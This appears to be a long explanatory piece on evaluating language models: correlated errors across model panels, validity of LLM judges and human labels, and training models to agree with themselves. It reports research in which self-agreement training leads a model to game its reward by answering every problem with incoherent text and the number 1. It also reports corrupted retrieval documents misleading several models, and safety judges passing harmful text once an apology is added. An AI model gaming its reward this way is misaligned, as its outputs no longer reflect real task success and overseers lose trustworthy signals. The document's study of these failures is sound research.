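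Choosing models for their diversity may also achieve little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the most diverse groups of models gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than equally capable groups, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without an answer key, that models share some errors. They gave the models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If two models each accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. The method misses models that accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

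### When every model reads the same documents

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model reads documents before it answers. If several models read the same documents, errors in those documents can mislead all of them. In a test reported in *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026), models from three vendors reached an agreement of 0.96 while giving the wrong answer almost 99 percent of the time, because all three had read the same corrupted documents. Agreement also rose as the documents became more uniformly false, so in this test it was a sign of error.

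Using three vendors gave little protection because the vendors were not the source of the mistake. Mohanty and colleagues suggest that separating the evidence matters more. If a system answers the question from each document separately and then compares the answers, one false document can affect only one answer. This works only if most of the documents are sound.

Models can also pick up errors from each other's answers. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) tested six agents that exchanged answers over five rounds on 1,317 questions. A false claim from one agent could enter the others' prompts and be repeated back as apparent confirmation. The hallucination rate was 11.8 percent without safeguards and 7.2 percent with a defence that checked claims against outside evidence, gave less weight to unreliable agents and sometimes isolated them. Because the defence combined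 several measures, these rates don't show how much the outside evidence contributed.

### Checks that don't depend on agreement

Some answers can be tested directly, and the tests differ in what they establish.

| Check | What it can verify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | Whether a statement matches a source | Whether the source is right |
| Running a program | How the program behaves on the inputs tried | How it behaves on other inputs |
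| Later outcomes | Whether a predicted event happened | Whether the forecast was sensible at the time |
| Proof checker | Whether a formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means what its readers think |

Retrieval is the most widely applicable of these checks and the least decisive. Ganesh and colleagues gave models Wikipedia passages for two sets of factual questions. The models gave consistently correct answers to more questions, but many errors that had persisted across prompts now appeared only with some wordings, because rewording a question often led the search system to a different passage. This is partly an improvement for consistency-based detectors, which catch errors more easily when they vary with wording. It also means that users who word a question differently may get different answers.

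Retrieved text is not always independent of the model. If a model wrongly says that aluminium is the lightest structural metal, a search that returns blogs making the same claim would seem to confirm it, but the model may have learned the error from those same blogs.

Running code gives a much more independent result. A short program can check whether 3691 is prime by dividing it by every whole number from 2 to 60, which is enough because 61 squared is more than 3691. It finds no divisor, so 3691 is prime, regardless of how many models have answered "No". For longer programs, developers write tests, which check only the cases they include. In Liu's experiment, which used both agreement and execution, a panel's programs passed a separate set of tests 95.2 percent of the time when they behaved alike, compared with 52.9 percent when their behaviour differed. The tests showed that agreement was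 a good guide in that experiment.

An evaluator can check a forecast, such as whether a company will go bankrupt within a year, against what later happens. The outcome comes too late to help with the original decision, and a single outcome is little evidence of whether a forecast of 70 percent was accurate. The evaluator needs many such forecasts to see whether about 70 percent of the events occurred.

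The strictest test is a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both came with versions for the proof checker Lean. Readers therefore don't have to trust the models that wrote the proofs or ask other models for an opinion, but they still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP, which is a far smaller task than checking the proof.

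These checks serve the purpose that laboratory, follow-up and family studies served for Robins and Guze in psychiatric diagnosis. A program's test results resemble a laboratory finding, and the outcome of a forecast resembles a follow-up study. Retrieval is more like reading a patient's old file, which is useful only if its author had better information than the present doctor. However, a failed test or a rejected proof concerns one answer, while psychiatry's validators test a whole category, so a disappointing family study doesn't show which patients have the wrong diagnosis. Psychiatrists also have to weigh conflicting validators, whereas a proof that passes the checker needs no other evidence.

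Many everyday uses of AI have no such check, which leaves their evaluators in much the same position as psychiatrists in 1980. No program can test whether a summary emphasizes the right points, a historian's interpretation is fair or a teacher has responded well to a confused student. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) gives an example from mathematics tutoring, in which three models diagnosed why students had gone wrong in 100 cases. The models agreed with one another at kappas of 0.76 to 0.78, but with a human consensus reference at only 0.52 to 0.60. Deciding whether the models or the human raters were right would take further evidence, such as how the students did on a follow-up problem.

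### How to report a detector's results

A single AUROC can hide a detector's main weakness because it averages over inconsistent errors, which vary between samples, and self-consistent errors, which repeat. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama-3.1-8B's inconsistent errors and 0.52 for its self-consistent ones. If 5 percent of a model's errors were self-consistent, as with Llama 3.2 1B, the combined AUROC would be 0.90. If 32 percent were, as with Llama 3.1 70B, it would be 0.79. The detector would seem to have become worse, although its performance on each kind of error would be unchanged. Researchers should therefore report the two scores separately, along with the share of errors of each kind.

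Users also need to know how often unanimous answers are right, because a detector doesn't flag them. That figure means little without the model's overall accuracy and the share of its answers that are unanimous. A report should also give the number of samples, the temperature and the rule for deciding whether two answers match.

For a panel, the corresponding figure is how often all its members give the same wrong answer. It should be measured on the kind of question the panel will face, because it ranged from zero to 14 percent across Liu's tests. The report should also state whether the models read the same documents.

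Agreement among a model's answers can be reliable enough to decide where to use computation but not to decide which answers a doctor should act on. Ding simulated a system that stops sampling once the answers agree and found that it needed 60 percent fewer samples with no loss of accuracy. But the same agreement was a poor reason to trust GPT-4.1's answers.

When unanimous errors are rare, researchers have to check many unanimous answers to measure them. If they check 100 and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Checking 1,000 without finding an error lowers that limit to about 0.3 percent.

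## Human raters and model judges

Checking a thousand unanimous answers takes people who can tell which are right. Their time is expensive, so evaluators often pay for human labels on a small sample and have a language model grade the rest. They decide whether to trust this LLM judge by measuring how often it agrees with the human labels.

### How a shared mistake passes from people to judges

Several annotators label each output in a sample, and the evaluator reports their kappa (agreement beyond chance) as a sign of good data. The majority label becomes the reference label. If an LLM judge matches enough of these labels, the evaluator accepts it and may report the match rate as the judge's accuracy. But the match rate measures how often the judge agrees with the majority of annotators, whose labels the evaluator trusted because the annotators agreed with one another.

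Taking the majority label removes careless mistakes, because tired annotators tend to slip on different outputs, but it doesn't remove mistakes that most annotators share. Suppose annotators grade 1,000 answers, 300 of which are wrong. A hundred of the wrong answers are so fluent and confident that every annotator marks them as right, and the annotators label the other 900 answers correctly. Their kappa is 1, but 100 of the reference labels are wrong.

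The evaluator then compares two LLM judges. Each makes 50 mistakes on the 900 answers that the annotators labelled correctly. Judge A also accepts the 100 persuasive wrong answers, while judge B rejects them all.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the reference on the other 900 answers | 850 | 850 |
| Matches with the reference on the 100 persuasive answers | 100 | 0 |
| Agreement with the reference labels | 95% | 85% |
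| True accuracy | 85% | 95% |

The evaluator would choose judge A, which is the worse judge. Hiring more annotators would not help if the same answers fooled them too.

### What human labels measure

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers adopted LLM judges without examining the human labels closely enough. Early studies defended the judges by showing that their scores correlated with human scores, which is good evidence only if the human scores are valid. The paper cites a review of twenty years of human evaluation in text generation, which found that researchers defined their criteria inconsistently, if at all, and often gave annotators vague instructions.

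Many researchers test LLM judges on SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated their fluency from 1 to 5, according to whether the sentences were grammatical and well written. Of three later studies that tested LLM judges on these summaries, one used its own definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the original definition but also tried a scale from 1 to 100, and the third gave the judge no definition. A high correlation with the human ratings is hard to interpret if the people and the models were answering different questions.

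Annotators may also make the same mistake because they can't check what they are rating. Someone who doesn't know whether a claim is true has to judge the answer mostly by how it reads, and a language model's wrong answer can read very well. The psychiatrists in Temerlin's experiment were in a similar position when a suggestion from eminent colleagues led most of them to diagnose psychosis in a healthy man.

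Comparing judges on two kinds of label shows how far human preference can differ from correctness. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, where experts had chosen the response they preferred from each pair, and on JudgeBench, where the labels record which response is objectively correct. These are the results for five of the judges:

| Judge | Kappa with human preference (rank) | Kappa with correctness (rank) |
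|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2) | 0.88 (1) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5) | 0.28 (20) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 (7) | 0.61 (9) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 (17) | 0.72 (5) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 (18) | 0.29 (19) |

Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 look about equally good as judges when tested only against human preferences. But GPT-5.4 picked the correct response 81 percent of the time and Llama 66 percent, when guessing would give about 50. The changes in rank are less informative than the kappas because all 21 judges scored similarly on human preference.

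These results show that matching people's preferences is weak evidence that a judge can recognize a correct answer. They don't prove that the experts were misled, because the two tests contain different questions and a person may reasonably prefer a response for being clearer.

Raw agreement with human labels can also overstate how well a judge matches human raters. Norman and colleagues found that judges matched 79 to 85 percent of the human preferences, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can't explain all of it. If the three labels (either response or a tie) were equally common, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, since the raw percentage leaves out every pair that the experts rated as a tie.

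### Judges that are stable but wrong

Evaluators often check a judge's reliability by repeating its ratings. Norman and colleagues ran 16 of their judges three to five times on the same pairs, at temperature 0. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges and one of the lowest kappas for correctness.

Position bias is a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair of responses in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins differed from one half. A judge with no bias would score 0, and one that always chose the same position would score 0.5. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 but a bias of 0.125, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of 0.002.

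Swapping the order of the responses reveals position bias that repeating the same prompt misses. When Norman and colleagues swapped the responses, Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 8 percent of the preference pairs and 25 percent of the harder correctness pairs. These changes were therefore a useful warning on the harder pairs, where the model was often wrong. Average repeatability hardly differed, at 0.94 on the preference pairs and 0.91 on the correctness pairs.

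Swapping the order of the responses can't reveal every bias, because a judge that favours confident answers will choose the more confident one in either position. Chehbouni and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding an apology to unsafe text could make a safety judge classify it as harmless, and another in which small changes led a judge to pass up to 100 percent of harmful outputs. Length seems to be less of a problem than it was. For all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, the correlation between a response's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011, although they tried only one set of instructions.

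Chehbouni and colleagues also review evidence of self-preference, in which judges give higher scores to responses from their own model family. The bias can be stronger when the graded model was trained on data generated by a model related to the judge. Self-preference is partly about style, but a judge may also approve a related model's wrong answer because both have learned the same mistake.

No single score covers all these problems. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) sets out separate experiments to test how closely a judge matches human labels, what biases it has, and how much its errors overlap with those of other judges.

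### How many votes a panel is worth

Evaluators often combine several judges to try to cancel out their individual faults. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used the effective number of votes to measure how much independent evidence such panels provide. The panels were tested on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, with one response in each pair labeled as better.

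| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The panel with the fewest effective votes was the most accurate, which is possible because the effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how good the judges are. (The 60 percent figure also makes the ten open judges look somewhat worse than they are, because Hossain and colleagues counted ties as errors and 13 percent of the votes were tied.) The three strongest judges came from different companies, yet combining them was only about one percentage point better than using an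 average member alone.

Some of the overlap among the strong judges could come from mistakes in the reference labels. Suppose 5 percent of the labels are wrong and each judge makes independent mistakes on 3 percent of the pairs. Each judge would then appear to be 92 percent accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.59, even though their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 percent of the labels at random and found that the correlation barely changed. But they did this for the ten open judges, which are wrong so often that a few bad labels make little difference. To settle the question for the strong judges, someone would have to recheck the pairs on which all three disagree with the label.

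The same uncertainty affects Kohli's panel of nine judges, which was worth about 2.2 independent votes. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference label was the majority opinion of 100 annotators. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1 percent of those answers were wrong by the reference. Independent judges of similar accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02 percent. But at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items, so some of the apparent errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. The panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on those 179 items, so ambiguity doesn't explain everything.

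A panel with a low effective number of votes may perform better or worse than its best judge. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judge configurations for labelling e-commerce data were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Kohli found the opposite on a second set of sentences, where the best single judge was right 84 percent of the time and the panel 78 percent. An evaluator needs trustworthy labels to find out whether a panel outperforms its best judge.

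The effective number matters more when researchers use a panel to compare two AI systems. If ten judges each vote on 100 pairs of responses, they produce 1,000 votes but not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues compared a method that treats every vote as independent with one that counts each pair once. In up to 28 percent of their simulated comparisons, the difference between the systems was statistically significant only under the first method. For questions about maths, the figure was at most 2 percent.

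### Judging replies to people with psychosis

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, used human labels and a panel of model judges to study whether chatbots reply safely to people with delusions or hallucinations. They turned 16 published case descriptions into first-person messages and collected replies from four models. They then consulted three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists and wrote seven yes/no criteria, such as whether a reply validates the user's delusion or fails to suggest professional help.

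Two people each applied the criteria to all 64 replies, making 448 judgments apiece, and agreed at a kappa of 0.80. They discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus, which became the reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the reference at a kappa of 0.75, Qwen at 0.68 and Kimi at 0.56. The majority vote of the three models reached 0.74, so adding Qwen and Kimi did not improve on Gemini alone.

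The title calls these evaluations clinically validated, but the reference is a consensus of two raters without clinical training, as Reese and colleagues acknowledge. Clinicians advised on the criteria, but the study did not test whether they would judge the replies the same way, or whether users fare better after replies that meet the criteria. Gemini's kappa shows that it can apply the written criteria almost as consistently as two lay raters, but not whether the criteria identify safe replies.

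### How a labelling guide can narrow the question

Reese and colleagues tried their criteria on three practice messages and reworded the criteria on which raters agreed poorly. The DSM-III task force had used the same remedy when it replaced general descriptions with explicit criteria. Clearer wording can help raters answer the intended question more consistently, but it can also replace that question with an easier one.

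The judges did best on the criterion about professional help, where Gemini's kappa was 1.00. The guide lists who counts as professional help, including doctors, helplines and "local authorities", so raters have little to interpret. But in one test message, the user carries a knife and believes the police are behind a plot to kill them. A reply that told this user to contact the local authorities would pass, although a clinician might consider that advice dangerous. Another criterion marks a reply down for giving any practical advice other than a referral, so telling the same user to put the knife away would count as a fault.

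Under a third criterion, any challenge to a delusion counts as unsafe. Reese and colleagues explain that challenging a user's beliefs is unlikely to help in this setting, but they also cite guidance for clinicians on encouraging patients to re-evaluate their beliefs. Two raters could therefore agree perfectly on whether a reply challenges a delusion even if neither knows whether it should.

Agreement was lowest on whether a reply embellishes a delusion (the panel's kappa was 0.34). Embellishment is harder to define, but it is one of the main dangers. In one case, a user believed that green shadows were trying to steal their magical powers, and Llama suggested building a protective barrier against them. Dropping this criterion would raise the overall kappa, but the evaluator would lose a way to catch such replies.

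An evaluator can detect this kind of narrowing by asking experts who have not seen the guide to judge each output in a sample as a whole. Suppose a new version of the guide raises kappa from 0.45 to 0.85, but the share of labels that match the experts' judgments falls from 78 to 70 percent. The raters are then answering a less useful question more consistently. It also helps to let raters report problems that no criterion covers and to record what they stop counting after each revision.

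Evaluators of AI can also plant errors, which psychiatrists can rarely do. They can change one fact in a correct answer, keep its length and tone the same, and count how many annotators and model judges notice. Rosenhan attempted the same test with pseudopatients, but an evaluator can repeat it hundreds of times at little cost and without deceiving a hospital. The test is fair only if the planted errors resemble the mistakes that models make.

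### When several ratings are defensible

Some outputs have no single right label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* how forcing raters to choose one can distort the evaluation of a model judge. Suppose 100 people rate a comment. Thirty find it clearly toxic, 30 find it clearly harmless, and 40 think either answer is reasonable. If those 40 all choose "not toxic", the vote is 70 to 30 for "not toxic", the same result as if 70 people had found the comment clearly harmless. The evaluator would then mark a judge wrong for answering "toxic", although 70 of the 100 raters would accept that answer.

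Guerdan and colleagues propose that raters select every answer they consider reasonable, and call the set of answers a rater selects a response set. They prove that even if raters make no mistakes, an evaluator can't reconstruct these sets from single choices unless the options cover every possibility, for example by including "maybe".

To account for raters who would accept more than one answer, researchers used an existing collection of online comments whose raters had given only single choices. They therefore had to assume how often someone who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If this never happened, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best of five judges, and its decisions about which comments to filter matched people's 61 percent of the time. If it happened 30 percent of the time, Claude's score fell to 55 percent, while Mistral Small's rose from 6 to 84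 percent. The swing suggests that Mistral Small flagged nearly every comment. Whether it ranked worst or best depended on how often raters would also have accepted "toxic", which nobody had asked them.

The later version of this work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen by standard validation performed as much as 31 percent worse than those chosen with response sets. In the earlier version's simulations, rater mistakes usually affected the choice of judge less than forced choices did. But the simulated judges did not share the raters' mistakes, so the simulations don't show what happens when people and judges make the same errors.

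For some questions, informed agreement is part of what makes a label correct. If a company bans insults, whether a borderline remark breaks the rule depends partly on how the people responsible for the policy understand "insult". If most readers find a condolence message cold, it has failed with those readers. The comparison with psychiatry doesn't hold here, because a follow-up study can show that a unanimous diagnosis predicted a patient's illness badly, but no laboratory finding could show that readers were wrong to find a message cold.

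Disagreement among raters about subjective questions can be informative. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that LLM judges tend to agree with one another more than people do, so using them to label hate speech or political views can hide real differences of opinion. Disagreement within a panel of LLM judges is a poor substitute for disagreement among people. In Kohli's study, how divided the judges were correlated at only 0.30 with how divided the annotators were. If 60 percent of readers like a joke and 40 percent find it offensive, a majority label records only that the joke is good. Reporting the full split, and who the readers were, preserves the minority's objection.

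Many AI outputs involve both taste and fact. Patients can judge whether a medical reply sounds kind, but their approval does not show that the recommended dose is right. A single "quality" rating mixes the two. With separate ratings, an evaluator can ask patients about the tone and check the dose against a drug reference.

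## What happens when models are trained to agree

Labels from people and model judges cost money, and on the hardest problems nobody may know the right answer. Some developers therefore train a model to agree with itself instead of using labels. Agreement is then the training target as well as something evaluators measure.

### Three ways to reward agreement

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. In maths, the reward usually comes from an answer key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the key with a vote. They call the method test-time reinforcement learning, because it trains a model on the same questions that will test it, without the answers. It works as follows:

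1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. A program extracts the final answers and treats the most common one as the label.
3. The program gives 32 of the replies a reward of 1 if they match the label and 0 if they don't.
4. Training adjusts the model to make the rewarded replies more likely, and the updated model produces the next set of replies.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues developed nearly the same method at the same time and also applied it to much larger sets of training problems.

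Other methods reward confidence without a vote. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards low entropy in the model's probabilities for the next token. An 80 to 20 split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.72 bits, while a 95 to 5 split has 0.29 bits and gets a higher reward. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewards "self-certainty", which measures how far these probabilities are from being equal across the vocabulary.

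Developers can also use agreement to select training data. They sample several solutions to each problem, keep the problems where most solutions agree, and train the model to imitate the solutions that reached the majority answer. Shafayat and colleagues note that earlier projects of this kind usually stopped after one or a few rounds.

Such a filter removes many errors but keeps the repeated ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, keeping only the unanimous answers raises the share of correct training examples from 70 to 91 percent. Training on the 60 wrong examples that remain reinforces errors the model already makes every time.

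A few verified answers can improve the selection of training data. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) trains a small verifier on a limited number of labelled examples and keeps the 10 percent of solutions on which the verifier is most certain. Filtering by the verifier's certainty instead of the model's agreement with itself brings some outside evidence into the training data.

### One question with two outcomes

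Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes", and a model answers "yes" 60 percent of the time and "no" 40 percent. For simplicity, assume it answers three times in each round. A "yes" matches the majority unless both other answers are "no", so it is rewarded with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. A "no" is rewarded with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Training therefore makes "yes" more likely.

If the right answer is "no" instead, the replies and rewards stay the same, so training still makes "yes" more likely. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Peize Ding, 2026), the average push towards an answer with probability *p* is

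*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The push is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below. It shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated rounds of training push the probability of the majority answer toward 1, as long as the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its probability. Training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the previous model. With that penalty, the ideal result of one round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2, an answer that starts at 60 percent rises to 75, 86 and 92 percent over three rounds, and passes 99.9 percent after ten. Real updates achieve only part of the ideal increase each round, but the proof doesn't require them to achieve all of it.

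With only three samples, the vote in this example would pick "no" about 35 percent of the time, so some updates push the model toward "no". *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this sampling error from cases where the model's most probable answer is wrong. Drawing more samples reduces only the sampling error.

To see how training affects answers to individual problems, He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 maths problems, using an entropy reward. The model's greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training strengthened the answer the model already preferred.

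### The gains

Zuo and colleagues nevertheless reported that single replies became much more accurate. AIME and AMC are US maths competitions. MATH-500 and GPQA are the maths and science question sets that Liu's panel also answered.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
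| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

All figures are percentages. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 12.9 to 40.2 percent means going from about 4 correct answers to 12. Zuo and colleagues write that every model in their main test improved by at least 105 percent on AIME, but their results show a gain of 74 percent for Qwen3-8B. Gains on GPQA were small, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell slightly. GPQA is also the benchmark where high agreement was a poor sign that GPT-4.1 was right.

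Some models improved by more than the voting theory seems to allow. If training only made each reply match the model's original majority answer, single replies could at best become as accurate as the original vote. Yet after training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single-reply accuracy on AMC was more than 20 percentage points higher than its original majority-vote accuracy.

### Why wrong labels can still help

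Zuo and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to what they call a "lucky hit", in which a reply gets the correct reward even though the label is wrong. Suppose ten replies to a hard problem are all wrong, two give 113, and the other eight give eight different numbers. 113 becomes the label because it is the most common answer. The other eight replies get a reward of 0, as they would if they were graded against an answer key, so 80 percent of the rewards are correct. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority label was right for only 37 percent of the problems, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct.

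This can't be the whole explanation, because in the example only the two replies that say 113 earn a reward, and 113 is wrong. Reward accuracy can be high even when training encourages only a wrong answer.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a better account. Each training update combines the signals from many problems and changes weights that all the problems share. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own signal accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update made the right answer more likely on 82 percent of them.

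Wrong labels do much more damage when their errors follow a common pattern, because independent errors largely cancel, as they do among Condorcet's voters. Wilson and colleagues compared updates trained on wrong labels with the correct update by their cosine, which is 1 if both push the model in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated. When they reversed 20 percent of the answer key's rewards at random, the cosine stayed at about 1, after a correction for sampling noise. When they reversed the same share by a rule based on the length of the reply, it fell to 0.29. At 31 percent, it was −0.13, so the update pushed the model slightly the wrong way.

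An answer key still gave better results. After 20 updates, training on majority labels raised Qwen3-4B-Base's single-reply accuracy on MATH-500 by 24 percentage points, close to the 26 points from training with a key. But the accuracy of a vote over 64 replies rose from 74.7 to only 77.2 percent with majority labels, compared with 84.5 percent with the key. Training on majority labels mostly helped by making one reply nearly as accurate as a vote. These runs were short and used one model, so they are weak evidence about longer training.

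### How training collapses

Shafayat and colleagues ran the training for longer, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DAPO, a set of 17,398 maths problems. They tested the model on three other sets. At first, it improved about as quickly as a model trained with an answer key. Its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates, at about 75 percent of the level that training with the key eventually reached, then fell sharply while the agreement reward jumped. After 1,200 updates, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the number 1.

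Answering 1 every time earns the highest possible reward, because all the replies match. This collapse goes further than the example with "yes" and "no", where the model settles on the majority answer for each question, because here it ended up giving the same answer to different questions.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 updates on problem sets of different sizes. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more, which may explain why Zuo and colleagues saw lasting gains on small benchmarks. In a harsher test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which almost all the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 updates, the majority answers were wrong on all 32, yet the model had improved on two other sets of maths problems.

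*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* explains the effect of the number of problems as a race between weights that mainly affect one problem and weights that affect all of them, such as those behind a general preference for one answer. Suppose half the problems lean towards "yes" and half towards "no", and chance moves the shared preference slightly towards "yes". The problems that lean towards "yes" then push the preference harder than the others push it back, so it grows. With three samples per problem, this happens while the probability of "yes" is between about 21 and 79 percent. With more problems, each gets a smaller share of the training and its answer takes longer to settle, which gives the shared preference more time to take over.

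In one simulation, the threshold was about 536 problems, although this depends on how strongly the problems are linked. Peize Ding then tested the idea on a small neural network. A version built without the shared preference never collapsed, and adding the preference back made it collapse.

Confidence rewards can fail in other ways. In the comparison by He and colleagues, a reward based on the probability of the whole reply produced very short replies, because each extra token lowers that probability. Entropy rewards, which average over tokens, produced repetitive text, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated more slowly. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

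### What delays collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 percent of DAPO, about 174 problems, and kept the answers. Accuracy on those problems peaked at nearly the same point in training as accuracy on the other test sets, so a small labelled sample was enough to choose when to stop.

They also had the original model vote once on every problem and used those stored labels throughout training. Accuracy was similar to that of the usual method, and training was much more stable because the model could no longer change its own labels. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but moved the model much less in the direction an answer key would have. The two findings are compatible, since stored labels can prevent collapse even if the model learns less from them.

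A curriculum of easier problems worked too. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO's problems on which the original model's answers agreed most, which they could select without an answer key. The model did not collapse in three passes through these problems, and it became about as accurate as a model trained on all of DAPO with an answer key. But its replies soon matched the majority answer about 90 percent of the time, which left little for further training to reward. They accept that the model might still collapse later.

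Other methods make it harder for a wrong answer to win the vote. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers across rephrased versions of a question, and its votes stayed accurate in tests where ordinary majority training declined sharply. This should help with errors that depend on a question's wording, but not with those that persist when the question is rephrased. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to correct a popular wrong answer before training rewards it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant each leading answer is and how often it changes, so the system can intervene before the right answer disappears.

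The starting model also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Llama models quickly earned nearly the full reward on their training problems but improved little on new ones. Their reasoning steps often did not support their final answers. Further training on maths texts and worked reasoning allowed a small Llama model to benefit from weak rewards, including those it generated itself.

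### What the training does to a detector

A wrong answer that training pushes close to certainty becomes a self-consistent error, which a consistency-based detector misses. The detector can therefore get worse even as the model improves. Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions. On 70 of them it gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, and on the other 30 it gives the wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With enough samples, the entropy of its answers to each question is about 0.72 bits in the first group and 0.97 bits in the second, so entropy perfectly identifies the questions on which the majority answer is wrong. If training then makes the model give its majority answer every time, single-reply accuracy rises from 68 to 70 percent, but entropy drops to zero on every question and the detector's AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5.

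Real training is less clear-cut, and the direct evidence is about calibration (whether confidence matches accuracy), not semantic entropy. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested released models that other researchers had trained with majority, entropy and self-certainty rewards. These models were somewhat more accurate than the originals, but their calibration was still relatively poor.

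Training with an answer key can also make models overconfident. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that this training raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect replies. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined models after ordinary post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions. Among answers the models gave a probability of at least 95 percent, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy inside the models' final layer did better, at 0.69 and 0.73, so some evidence of error remained after the samples had stopped varying. An agreement reward directly encourages greater certainty in wrong answers whenever the majority is wrong, while training with an answer key produces it as a side effect.

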